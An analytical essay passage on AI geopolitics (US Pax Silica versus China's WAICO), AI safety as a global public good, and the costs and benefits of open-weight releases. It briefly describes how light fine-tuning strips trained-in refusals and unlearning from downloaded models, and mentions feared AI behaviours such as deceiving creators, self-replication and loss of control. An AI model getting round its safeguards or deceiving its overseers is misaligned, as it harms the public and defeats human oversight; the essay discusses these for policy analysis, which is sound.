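In its official texts, the US government treats AI as a source of national advantage and a product for American companies to sell abroad, preferably to friendly countries. It does not call AI a public good. Most other countries have no company near the frontier, and their governments ask mainly for computing power, data and skills. Many would like help from both Washington and Beijing, and so far hardly any have had to choose.

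### AI as an American export

Under President Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has been much cooler toward the UN. Its July 2025 plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", calls for exporting the whole American AI stack, from chips to applications and technical standards, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that countries the United States fails to supply will turn to its rivals. The day the plan was released, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI exports programme, in which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers and the government can help with loans and guarantees.

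Washington and Beijing therefore both want their own technology in as many countries as possible. The American texts are franker about the commercial motive.

The Action Plan also favours open models. It says that start-ups can use them without depending on one provider, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It lets developers decide whether to release a model. An American model released for these reasons would be as close to a public good as an open Chinese one.

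American officials object most strongly to UN governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi, where he recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The White House's summary of the visit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), describes "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The United States also voted that month against appointing the UN's scientific panel.

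The United States objects more to international institutions with authority over AI than to talks with other countries. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). But he was open to coordinating with other countries against cyberattacks and threats to physical infrastructure. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

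There is a reasonable case for the American approach, because companies that sell chips and models can deliver them, while the UN's proposed AI fund has no confirmed pledges. But poor countries can't afford much of what is on sale. Customers also depend on the seller's government. In June 2026, foreign users of Anthropic's best models lost access when a US order led the company to suspend it.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

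The main American partnership is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate and looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement.

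Many reports confuse Pax Silica's members with the Statement's signatories. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) puts Pax Silica's membership at 35, but also reports that Bahrain signed the Statement without being admitted as a member.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind AI, including frontier models, chips, networks and energy. They also intend to invest together. In return for access, they undertake to cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology, to screen investments more carefully, and to act against dumping and overcapacity. The Declaration does not name China, but China is the main target of complaints about dumping and overcapacity.

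These obligations are weak because the Declaration is not binding, and the words "endeavor" and "intend" leave each government free to do little. The Declaration also contains no rule against joining other organisations, which became important later in the summer.

The AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, asks even less of its signatories, which mostly state the direction they want to go in. They support regulation that encourages innovation, hope to expand access to computing power, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. They also want to advance trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models".

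| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First signed** | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| **Signatories** | 25 in August 2026 | 35 | 38 in November 2026 |
| **Legal force** | None | None | An agreement that members ratify |
| **What members are offered** | Access to technology, joint investment | Cooperation on computing power, energy and models | Standards, training, open-source cooperation |
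| **What they owe** | Help protecting sensitive technology and reducing risky dependence | Support for innovation-friendly rules | Not yet clear |
| **Some signatories** | Japan, India, Philippines, Argentina, Kazakhstan | Japan, Qatar, Bahrain, Kazakhstan | China, Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan |

In economic terms, Pax Silica is a club, since its members decide who is "trusted" and can keep everyone else out. But much of what it deals in, such as chips and minerals, is a private good. Members can all simultaneously hold the right to be considered for projects and exports that outsiders can't have.

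The United Arab Emirates shows what a country may have to do for the United States to trust it with advanced chips. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reports that the company offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. Such a system would reassure Washington that nobody had diverted the chips to China, but it would also let a foreign government monitor a country's data centres fairly closely.

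Some of Pax Silica's benefits would reach countries outside it. Kazakhstan's Eurasian Resources Group plans a plant to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. If it opens, the extra supply should help buyers everywhere. Reducing China's hold on critical minerals is probably the most widely shared benefit Pax Silica could bring, although Chinese exporters would lose out.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, Bean supports the initiative but finds "few tangible outcomes" so far. These include a training programme with Stanford University, a project to modernise customs and shipping in Panama, an AI and manufacturing park in the Philippines, and a proposed investment fund. He warns that the approach will fail if partners see no clear benefits. The same warning could apply to WAICO, which is younger and has delivered less.

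### The draft letter

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning governments not to join rival initiatives (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). According to the report, the letter says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that countries cannot combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed US official summarized the message as "you can't have it both ways".

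The draft did not name China or WAICO, though the official referred to an initiative "designed by China". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

The draft has a gap in its reasoning. It is addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but it invokes a commitment from the Declaration, which only 25 had signed. Bahrain, for example, would be warned about the duties of members even though it had not been admitted as one. Even for full members, exclusivity would be a new condition, since the Declaration does not mention it.

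The phrase about conflicting expectations is also open to dispute. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) suggests asking what Kazakhstan has actually promised through WAICO and whether those promises affect particular Pax Silica projects. A training course in Shanghai seems unlikely to interfere with uranium sales to American power stations, but a data centre that held restricted American chips and followed standards drafted by a Chinese-led body might be a problem. The passages Reuters quoted from the draft do not distinguish between such cases.

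ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that the State Department had still not sent the letter on 19 August. It is not publicly known whether the department ever sent it. In early September, Радио Азаттык's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, described Kazakhstan as the only country in both blocs and reported that it was being asked to choose between them.

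China had already prepared an answer in July, when it submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity. The paper argued that each country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and that none should have to take sides. It also opposes "exclusive arrangements", according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. This position will appeal to governments that want to deal with both the United States and China. China risks little by taking it, since China is the newcomer in most of these markets and gains when customers are free to switch.

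### What developing countries ask for

On 31 July 2026 China's UN mission held a briefing for representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations. Moses Jeres, from Zambia's mission, said computing power remains the main constraint for most African countries. He said they have ambition and talent but lack computing infrastructure, good data and comparable standards. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said developing countries need not only finished AI products but also the data, computing power, models, tools and technical support to develop and adapt AI themselves.

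China Daily (2026) reported these remarks from an event whose host was promoting WAICO, so both speakers' praise for the results of the Shanghai conference is unsurprising. The needs they described are still credible, because computing power also ranked near the top in the UN's 2024 survey of obstacles.

African governments had made similar requests before WAICO existed. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which they endorsed in July 2024, calls for infrastructure, data, skills and investment, and for protection against harms such as bias and lost jobs. In Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77 and China, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies and other unfair practices that hold back developing countries. China used nearly the same language about monopolies in its AI initiative a month later. Some of what sounds like Chinese rhetoric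 is therefore a position that most developing countries had already adopted.

Very little of this is a request for a public good. Openly published data and Jeres's comparable standards would be public goods. Calling AI a global public good does not provide computing power or technical support.

The United States and China have both made vague promises about computing power. Jeres said the Shanghai undertakings on computing infrastructure were "of real consequence", but China has attached numbers only to its offers of training places and a weather-warning system. The AI Opportunity Statement mentions expanding access to computing power but gives no quantity, price or date. A health ministry in Lusaka that wanted the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 could not learn from either text whom to ask.

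Ahmad's distinction between using AI products and developing AI counts more against the American offer than the Chinese one. A package of hosted American services could be excellent and still leave Pakistani engineers unable to change the model. Open weights would help them do that, but usually wouldn't give them the data Ahmad also asked for.

### India and the European Union

India has tried to stay on good terms with everyone while moving closer to the United States. In February 2026 it hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits, the first in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, as did the European Union, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration from the previous summit, in Paris.

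The declaration is not binding, which helps explain why so many countries endorsed it. Its seven "pillars" include democratising AI resources, access for social empowerment, developing people's skills, and secure and trusted AI. Like the UN's texts, it covers both access and safety, and it doesn't require governments to give anything up for either. MeriTalk described the declaration as a shift toward voluntary safety measures and faster innovation, which suited the Trump administration.

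India also joined Pax Silica during the summit, on 20 February, after some Indian politicians and commentators had complained that it was not a founding member. It has not signed the WAICO agreement. India presents itself as a voice of the Global South but has chosen the American-led supply-chain group, where it hopes to find chips and investment. Its rivalry with China, including a disputed border, makes a Chinese-led organisation less attractive to India than to Indonesia.

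The European Union, by contrast, can afford to buy AI but worries about depending on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 it adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act to make its semiconductor supply more resilient. Shortly afterwards it signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a contribution to "tech sovereignty", on the ground that international cooperation makes European technology more competitive.

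That argument is stronger for minerals and chips than for frontier models. Europe cannot mine all its own minerals or make every kind of chip, so more reliable suppliers would leave it less exposed to any one of them. But for frontier models, it depends most on the United States. After the American order on Anthropic's models, European lawmakers redoubled their calls for digital independence, Tao and Sun note, citing Reuters. The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration within two weeks of that order, but the Declaration does not guarantee Europe against another one, because it only promises to "endeavor" to provide access.

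Europe, China and the United States all now talk about "sovereignty" in AI, but they mean different things by it. ChinaTechNews observes that Europeans mostly mean control over their infrastructure and data. China's usage stresses freedom from interference by other governments. The White House offers allies "sovereign" AI built from American technology and free of UN rules. A country that ran its own data centre but needed Washington's permission to get replacement chips could be sovereign in the American sense but not in the European one.

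### Who has joined both camps?

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the WAICO agreement. It joined the American initiative in late June 2026 and the Chinese one three weeks later. If the Declaration has 25 signatories and WAICO has 38, then 62 countries have signed at least one, and most of the UN's 193 members, about 130, have signed neither.

No African government is among the known signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, while ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African. Latin America and Southeast Asia are split. Argentina, Chile, Panama, Singapore and the Philippines are in the American group, while Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Indonesia and Vietnam are in the Chinese one. Pax Silica mostly recruits countries that have something the supply chain needs, such as minerals, factories, ports or money. Poor countries that mainly need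 help have less to offer Pax Silica, and WAICO requires little of them.

Kazakhstan has a lot to offer. The Times of Central Asia reports that the country produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, and for decades its governments have followed what they call a multi-vector foreign policy, keeping useful relations with competing powers instead of aligning with one. Signing twice was consistent with that policy and had few drawbacks.

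Washington has been publicly warm toward Kazakhstan. On 17 September, a month after the report about the letter, the US consul general in Almaty said the relationship had "never been stronger". *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that American and Kazakh companies had reached agreements worth $17 billion over the past year, and that Trump had invited President Tokayev to the December G20 summit in Miami. This suggests that American officials value the minerals more than they mind the second membership, and that they might be less patient with a country that has no uranium. They may still be pursuing the matter in private.

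Other governments hedge without joining both sides' initiatives. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that states manage their dependencies across the layers of the technology, such as models and chips, instead of choosing sides. A ministry might want a Chinese open model because it can download and adapt it, and American chips because they are the best available. If it gave up either supplier, it would lose something that the other could not easily replace.

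The United States evidently sees a use for working with at least one WAICO country. Bean notes that the second phase of its Panama customs project is due to include Indonesia, which is not a party to Pax Silica. Indonesia has signed the WAICO agreement. Washington would have to reconsider such plans if it applied the draft letter's principle strictly.

Hedging will probably become harder as commitments become more definite. If Kazakhstan follows China in ratifying the WAICO agreement, it will have a formal obligation to the Chinese-led body and only a political one to the American group. Ratification would therefore be a better test than the July ceremony of whether Washington will let a partner belong to both.

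## What does it mean to call AI safety the public good?

Washington and Beijing both want their AI used in as many countries as possible. People who call AI safety the global public good worry instead that an accident or attack involving a very capable system in one country could hurt people in all the others. If they are right, everyone has an interest in how carefully a few companies work, including people who never use those companies' products.

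### The Venice statement and its forerunners

The best-known version of the claim comes from a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) between Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signatories, about a third of them from China. They include three winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, as did researchers from two competing AI companies, Anthropic in the United States and Zhipu AI in China.

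IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that AI may surpass human intelligence within decades or much sooner, that losing control of it or misusing it could be catastrophic for everyone, and that nobody yet has the science to prevent this. It concludes that states must recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global. It calls for states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over capabilities.

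*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already called AI safety a public good that "may be underfunded by default", and had proposed a joint international research project partly for that reason. A Chinese working report called "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" came out at the Shanghai conference two months before the Venice meeting. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) translates the "good" in the Venice claim as *chanpin* ("product"), the word Chinese diplomats also use. Chinese readers therefore see their government use almost the same phrase for AI as their scientists use for safety from AI.

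Blomquist and colleagues examined the idea in a March 2025 paper. Its sixteen authors include researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, and one of them, Robert Trager, had signed the Venice statement. The paper is more tentative than that statement. It recommends no particular policy and ends with a long list of research questions, including how far the language of global public goods has ever driven collective action.

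### Knowledge, tests and outcomes

In this debate, "safety" can mean knowledge of how to make AI systems safe, shared tests and standards, or the absence of catastrophe. Only the last meets both economic criteria for a public good, non-rivalry and non-excludability, without conditions.

| What people call safety | Does one use leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? | What the supply mostly depends on |
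|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how to make systems safe | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | The best contributor |
| Shared tests and standards | Not the documents; yes for testers' time and machines | Yes, through secrecy or membership | Enough participants |
| No catastrophe | No | No | The least careful capable developer |

Shared testing has so far looked more like a club good than a public good. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, but not China. According to Concordia AI (2024), Wei Kai, who directs AI research at a Chinese government-linked institute, had argued at a forum in Shanghai a few months earlier that independent testers provide a public good because they reduce safety costs for industry. That is true of a tester's published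 findings, which any number of companies can use, but the tester's time is rival, since time spent on one company's system is not available for another's.

Tests are also unusual because publishing the questions can spoil them, so a testing body has good reason to keep some of the questions secret. A standard for how to run the test can still be public.

The last column of the table is based on a distinction that Blomquist and colleagues borrow from the economics of public goods. For a "best-shot" good, one very good contribution is enough. If a laboratory anywhere finds a reliable way to prove that a model will behave as intended, and publishes it, everyone can use it. For a "weakest-link" good, the poorest contribution sets the level for all. In a 1983 example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, the residents of an island each build a stretch of the sea wall, and the sea comes in at the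 lowest stretch.

If each developer's contribution has a score, the two cases are:

Knowledge = max(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ)

Outcome = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Suppose three companies with equally powerful models score 9, 8 and 2 out of 10 for both research and precautions. The world's published safety knowledge can reach 9, the highest score, but its protection against catastrophe is only 2, the lowest. If the best company improves to 10, the knowledge improves but the protection doesn't. Equating protection with the lowest score is too pessimistic, since careful companies can help detect and contain a careless one's mistakes. This measure also covers only developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, so a careless student with a small model doesn't reduce the world's protection.

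The difference matters for who should pay. A rich country might fund safety research alone because the research is worth more to it than the full cost, just as the United States paid for GPS. But no country can ensure safety alone if a developer elsewhere is careless. It has to persuade, help or stop that developer, which is much harder than paying for research.

### Why safety can call for withholding

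Suppose that delaying a powerful model for six months would cost its developer $5 billion in sales but spare a hundred countries an average of $200 million each in expected damage. The delay would prevent $20 billion in expected damage at a cost of $5 billion. But the developer's own country would bear most of the cost and get only a small part of the benefit, so its government may well tell the company to release the model on schedule. This is free riding again, except that here the contribution is delaying a release.

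Restraint, unlike giving money, may also achieve very little unless most of the capable developers practise it. A country's donation to a vaccine programme still vaccinates some children even if its neighbours don't donate. But if a company holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one, the first company loses sales and the danger is there anyway.

The Venice scientists proposed three ways to deal with this. National safety authorities would agree to register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies, with "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response. Developers of the most capable models would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research, including into ways to check safety claims made by developers and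 other states.

IDAIS would enforce some of this by making market access conditional on meeting global standards. This makes economic sense because other countries can keep a careless country's companies out of their markets, even though nobody can exclude that country from the benefits of a world without AI disasters.

Promises about AI need checking because they are easy to break. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a country might sign a safety agreement and continue development in secret. It also describes an open reversal, in which a US administration dropped its predecessor's 2023 order requiring companies with powerful models to share safety details with the government. The Venice scientists suggest audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips to verify claims, though they say researchers still have to develop most of these.

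The proposals cover only part of AI. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing, so a model that diagnoses cassava disease would hardly be affected. Above the threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a safety case before a company trains the model further or deploys it. In the longer term, the scientists want an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, which goes well beyond delaying a release and further than any of the UN texts.

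The statement's demands would be hard to meet for a downloadable model, though it does not mention open weights. The scientists want developers to monitor advanced systems after deployment and to shut a model down safely if someone runs it outside the conditions it was designed for. A developer can do that when it hosts the model, but not once someone has downloaded a copy.

Some experts doubt that governments will soon agree to anything so demanding. At the Shanghai forum, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a co-author of the 2025 paper, argued for "safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own precautions while Chinese and American experts exchange what they learn. Blomquist and colleagues observe that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or local rules and became international later. This route is more realistic, and it would raise the general level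 of care. But it does little about the weakest-link problem of a developer whose government isn't interested.

### Objections about power and fairness

One objection is that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. A firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the engineers and auditors for a safety case, but a new competitor may not be able to. The larger firm may also have more influence over the threshold at which the rules apply. The usual reply is that the threshold exempts small models, so the burden falls mostly on the leaders. That reply is fairly good today, but it weakens with time because the best open models are only months behind closed ones. A fixed threshold that covers a handful of rich companies this year could cover many more developers before long, and raising it to spare those developers would also exempt models with dangerous capabilities.

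Blomquist and colleagues have the opposite worry, that if calling safety a public good makes it everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk will feel less responsible. They also think companies might invest less in safety research if they expect to pay for it and share the results. Public funding would help with the second problem. For the first, they suggest starting with national and regional rules, which can keep responsibility from being diluted.

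Critics also object that rich countries decide what counts as a risk. The list of Venice signatories supports this objection, since every institution it names is in China, Singapore, North America or Europe, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Blomquist and colleagues cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who argue that rules presented as neutral can become a means of economic control. Blomquist and colleagues also compare developing countries' worry that AI safety rules will slow their growth with their earlier worry about limits on emissions. The earlier worry led to the UN climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones have heavier ones. A poor country that has never trained a large model could have to follow AI safety rules that other countries wrote to deal with dangers it did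 not create.

Defenders can reply that a catastrophe would harm people in Zambia whether or not a Zambian had helped define it, and that poor countries would probably have fewer resources to recover. That gives Zambia good reason to want strict rules for companies in California and Hangzhou, but it doesn't justify leaving Zambia out of writing them. A government that had no say may reasonably suspect that the rules serve someone else. The UN's scientific panel, which has no more than two members from any country, answers this objection better than anything in the Venice statement.

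A related objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, and from the exclusion of most people from its benefits. The Venice statement is almost entirely about extreme risks. Blomquist and colleagues use a wider definition of safety that includes bias and privacy, but preventing those harms fits the economic definition of a public good less neatly. If a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applicants in one country, correcting it mainly helps those applicants, and their own government can order the correction. The correction is therefore less of a *global public good* but no less important, since the label indicates where countries need one another's help, not how much a harm matters.

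Preventing a catastrophe also doesn't give anyone access to AI. Some people argue that safe, advanced AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that the distribution of AI matters less. Blomquist and colleagues reply that developing countries can hardly justify waiting, because if they have no part in developing AI and making its rules now, they could lose both the early benefits and any say over the later ones.

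### When safety research makes AI more capable

The technical objection is that sharing safety research can spread the capabilities it is meant to control. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. In the terms used above, publishing such a method raises the best score for knowledge but may also give a careless developer a more powerful model.

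*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the product of a conference of AI scientists from several regions, offers a partial answer. Some safety advances give hardly any competitive advantage, so rivals can share them, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Blomquist and colleagues count incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content among these advances. They think alignment research and reliability improvements are much harder to separate from capabilities.

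Research that reduces a model's mistakes can make it safer in a hospital but also more useful to a criminal. For such research, the 2025 paper suggests selective disclosure or trusted intermediaries, which would share the main findings and protect sensitive details. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests publishing safety findings for everyone and licensing commercially valuable inventions to member states at an affordable price. Both arrangements turn part of a public good back into a club good. They also require somebody to decide which findings are safe to publish, and companies would have an incentive to describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, which critics call "safety-washing".

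### The two camps are not two countries

The people who want to share AI and those who want to restrain it don't divide into China and the West. Bengio signed the Venice statement and, in the same month, co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration on scientific understanding of AI, whose signatories wanted to foster AI itself as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*. Officials from the Chinese company Alibaba and the American Center for AI Safety also signed the Manhattan Declaration. Xue Lan, who signed the Venice statement, also co-wrote the August 2026 People's Daily article celebrating Kimi K3 as an open model.

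Chinese scientists have also asked for strict limits on AI development. At the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants wanted to ban systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. At the Shanghai forum that July, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University proposed spending 10% of AI research and development on safety and security, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported spending one-third. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the IDAIS statements in making policy. Zhang co-founded the meetings, so he may be biased, but Xi's later remarks on loss of control make his claim more plausible.

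These agreements are real, but they come from a fairly small group, and many of the same names appear on the Venice statement, the 2025 paper and the programme of the Shanghai forum. They show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on what to fear and what to do about it. They are much weaker evidence that governments will take on the burden of doing it. The American government rejects global AI governance, so its position is far from that of the American scientists who signed in Venice.

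### A report that asks for both

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) tries to combine the two claims. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Venice signatory and former member of the UN's Advisory Body, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-author of the 2025 paper. Experts from several other countries contributed, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The report appeared in November 2025 and again as a preprint a year later.

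Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues demand about as much on safety as the Venice scientists. They warn of AI escaping human control, and they invoke the "barrel effect", a Chinese version of the weakest link. A barrel holds water only up to its shortest plank, and a gap in one country's rules can likewise endanger everyone. They want an emergency system that could quickly suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or halt a dangerous deployment. Strikingly for a report from Beijing, theirs also lists open-source algorithms among the sensitive resources that need international rules.

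They defend every country's right to develop and use AI just as firmly, and note that, relative to income, African buyers pay 10 to 30 times as much for AI chips as buyers in rich countries. They propose development funds, special bonds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building technological capacity. They report that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Their remedy, which resembles the climate principle, is for the leading developers to assess the risks of frontier models and for the countries those models affect to have the right to supervise them.

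The team criticises export controls and "technological blockades" in language close to the Chinese government's. It argues that such measures have failed to stop the spread of AI and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The claim about cooperation is plausible, since a government that cannot buy chips has little reason to trust the seller's advice on how to use them. The claim that controls have failed is harder to reconcile with the team's own emergency plan, because if they cannot stop AI from spreading, a UN-backed order to restrict its spread would face many of the same difficulties.

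The team's distinction is mostly about authority. An American export ban and an international emergency order might stop the same shipment of chips, but Washington alone decides on the ban, while many countries would have agreed on the procedure for the order. The distinction is reasonable, and poorer countries have good reason to prefer the international version. But that version requires a body with the power to act against a leading AI state, and the team's proposed UN platform would gain that power only if the United States and China consented.

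## When does wider access to AI increase danger, and when does it reduce it?

Holding back a capable model protects people only if the harm prevented outweighs the benefits delayed. That depends on how many people would use the model, how likely they are to misuse it, and how much damage a single user could do. Since 2025, companies and government institutes have tested how much open models could help an attacker.

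### A simple calculation

Suppose n people get access to a model. Each of them gains b and has a small probability, p, of causing a disaster that costs H. The disaster can happen only once, and the users act independently. The probability that none of them causes it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

Net benefit = nb − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]H

Let p be one in 10,000, and let H be either 20,000b or 1,000,000b. If b is $1,000, the smaller disaster, which might be a bad cyberattack on a group of hospitals, costs $20 million, and the larger one costs $1 billion.

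| Users | Cost of the disaster | Total gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000b | 1,000b | 1,903b | −903b |
| 100,000 | 20,000b | 100,000b | about 20,000b | about +80,000b |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000b | 1,000b | about 95,000b | about −94,000b |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000b | 100,000b | about 1,000,000b | about −900,000b |

With the $20 million disaster, giving access to 1,000 people does more harm than good on average, but giving it to 100,000 is a net benefit. Somebody in the larger group is almost certain to cause the disaster, but the loss can't exceed $20 million, and the gains grow with every user. With the $1 billion disaster, access does net harm in both groups, and it would take about a million users for the gains to match the loss.

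The answer therefore depends mainly on how large the worst harm is compared with everything people could gain. Translation software is well worth having even though swindlers use it. If the worst harm is a pandemic that kills millions of people, wide access makes sense only if p is extremely small. The calculation also ignores who bears the loss, which may fall on people who never used the model, such as the patients in those hospitals.

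### Changing the assumptions

Many harms can happen more than once. After one criminal attacks a hospital, another can attack a bank. If every user can cause a separate harm, the expected loss is npH and the net benefit is n(b − pH). In the $20 million example, pH is 2b, so each user does twice as much expected damage as good. The 100,000 users who previously produced an expected net benefit of 80,000b now produce an expected net loss of 100,000b, and each additional user increases that loss by b.

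Some users also prevent harm. If hospitals use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, attackers succeed less often. In the example with repeated harms, wide access produces a net benefit only if defensive use cuts p by more than half. A cut of 60% would turn the loss of 100,000b into a gain of 20,000b.

The third change is that an equally capable model is already public. Anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that one, so the new release adds hardly any danger. Researchers call the added danger "marginal risk". But the added benefit is smaller too, because honest users also have the other model. A developer who claims that a release adds great benefit and no danger should be able to explain what honest users can do with the new model that criminals can't.

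Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept marginal risk as a test but warn that small increases add up. Their framework comes from the AI safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese maker of the open GLM models. If each new model raised the expected harm by only 10% over the one before, ten releases would multiply it by about 2.6. They add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what people can already get.

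### Why publishing weights is different

A company can widen access by letting more people use a model on the company's computers or by publishing the weights. With hosted access, it can still change p and n later. It can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

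Suppose a company believes that one user in 10,000 will do serious harm, and finds a month later that the true figure is one in 1,000. If it hosts the model, it can shut the service down immediately. If it has published the weights, it can only issue a warning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, the company has a reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them. In the meantime, honest users go without the benefits of wider access.

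Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Once the weights are public, the developer relies mainly on protections trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo these protections. Some leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge failed after as few as ten additional training examples. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, as a health ministry might if it retrained a model on its own clinic records.

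Most people couldn't alter a large model, but once one skilled team has removed the safeguards, anybody can download that team's version. The chance that an ordinary user does harm therefore depends partly on what the most capable users have already done, which undermines the assumption that users act independently.

Hardware requirements provide some protection against misuse. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, more than most petty criminals can afford. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But many ministries can't afford the hardware either, and a rich criminal gang may find it easier to rent 64 accelerators than a poor health ministry does.

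People misuse hosted models too, and some services that let customers retrain these models have allowed customers to override the safeguards. But the provider has a chance to notice misuse and can repair a flaw for all users at once. When someone finds a flaw in an open model, each organisation that runs a copy has to install the repair itself, and some never will.

Tse and colleagues list only misuse and accidents as risks that open weights add. They leave out loss of control over AI systems and "systemic" risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes either worse than keeping the model closed.

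### When the most optimistic developer decides

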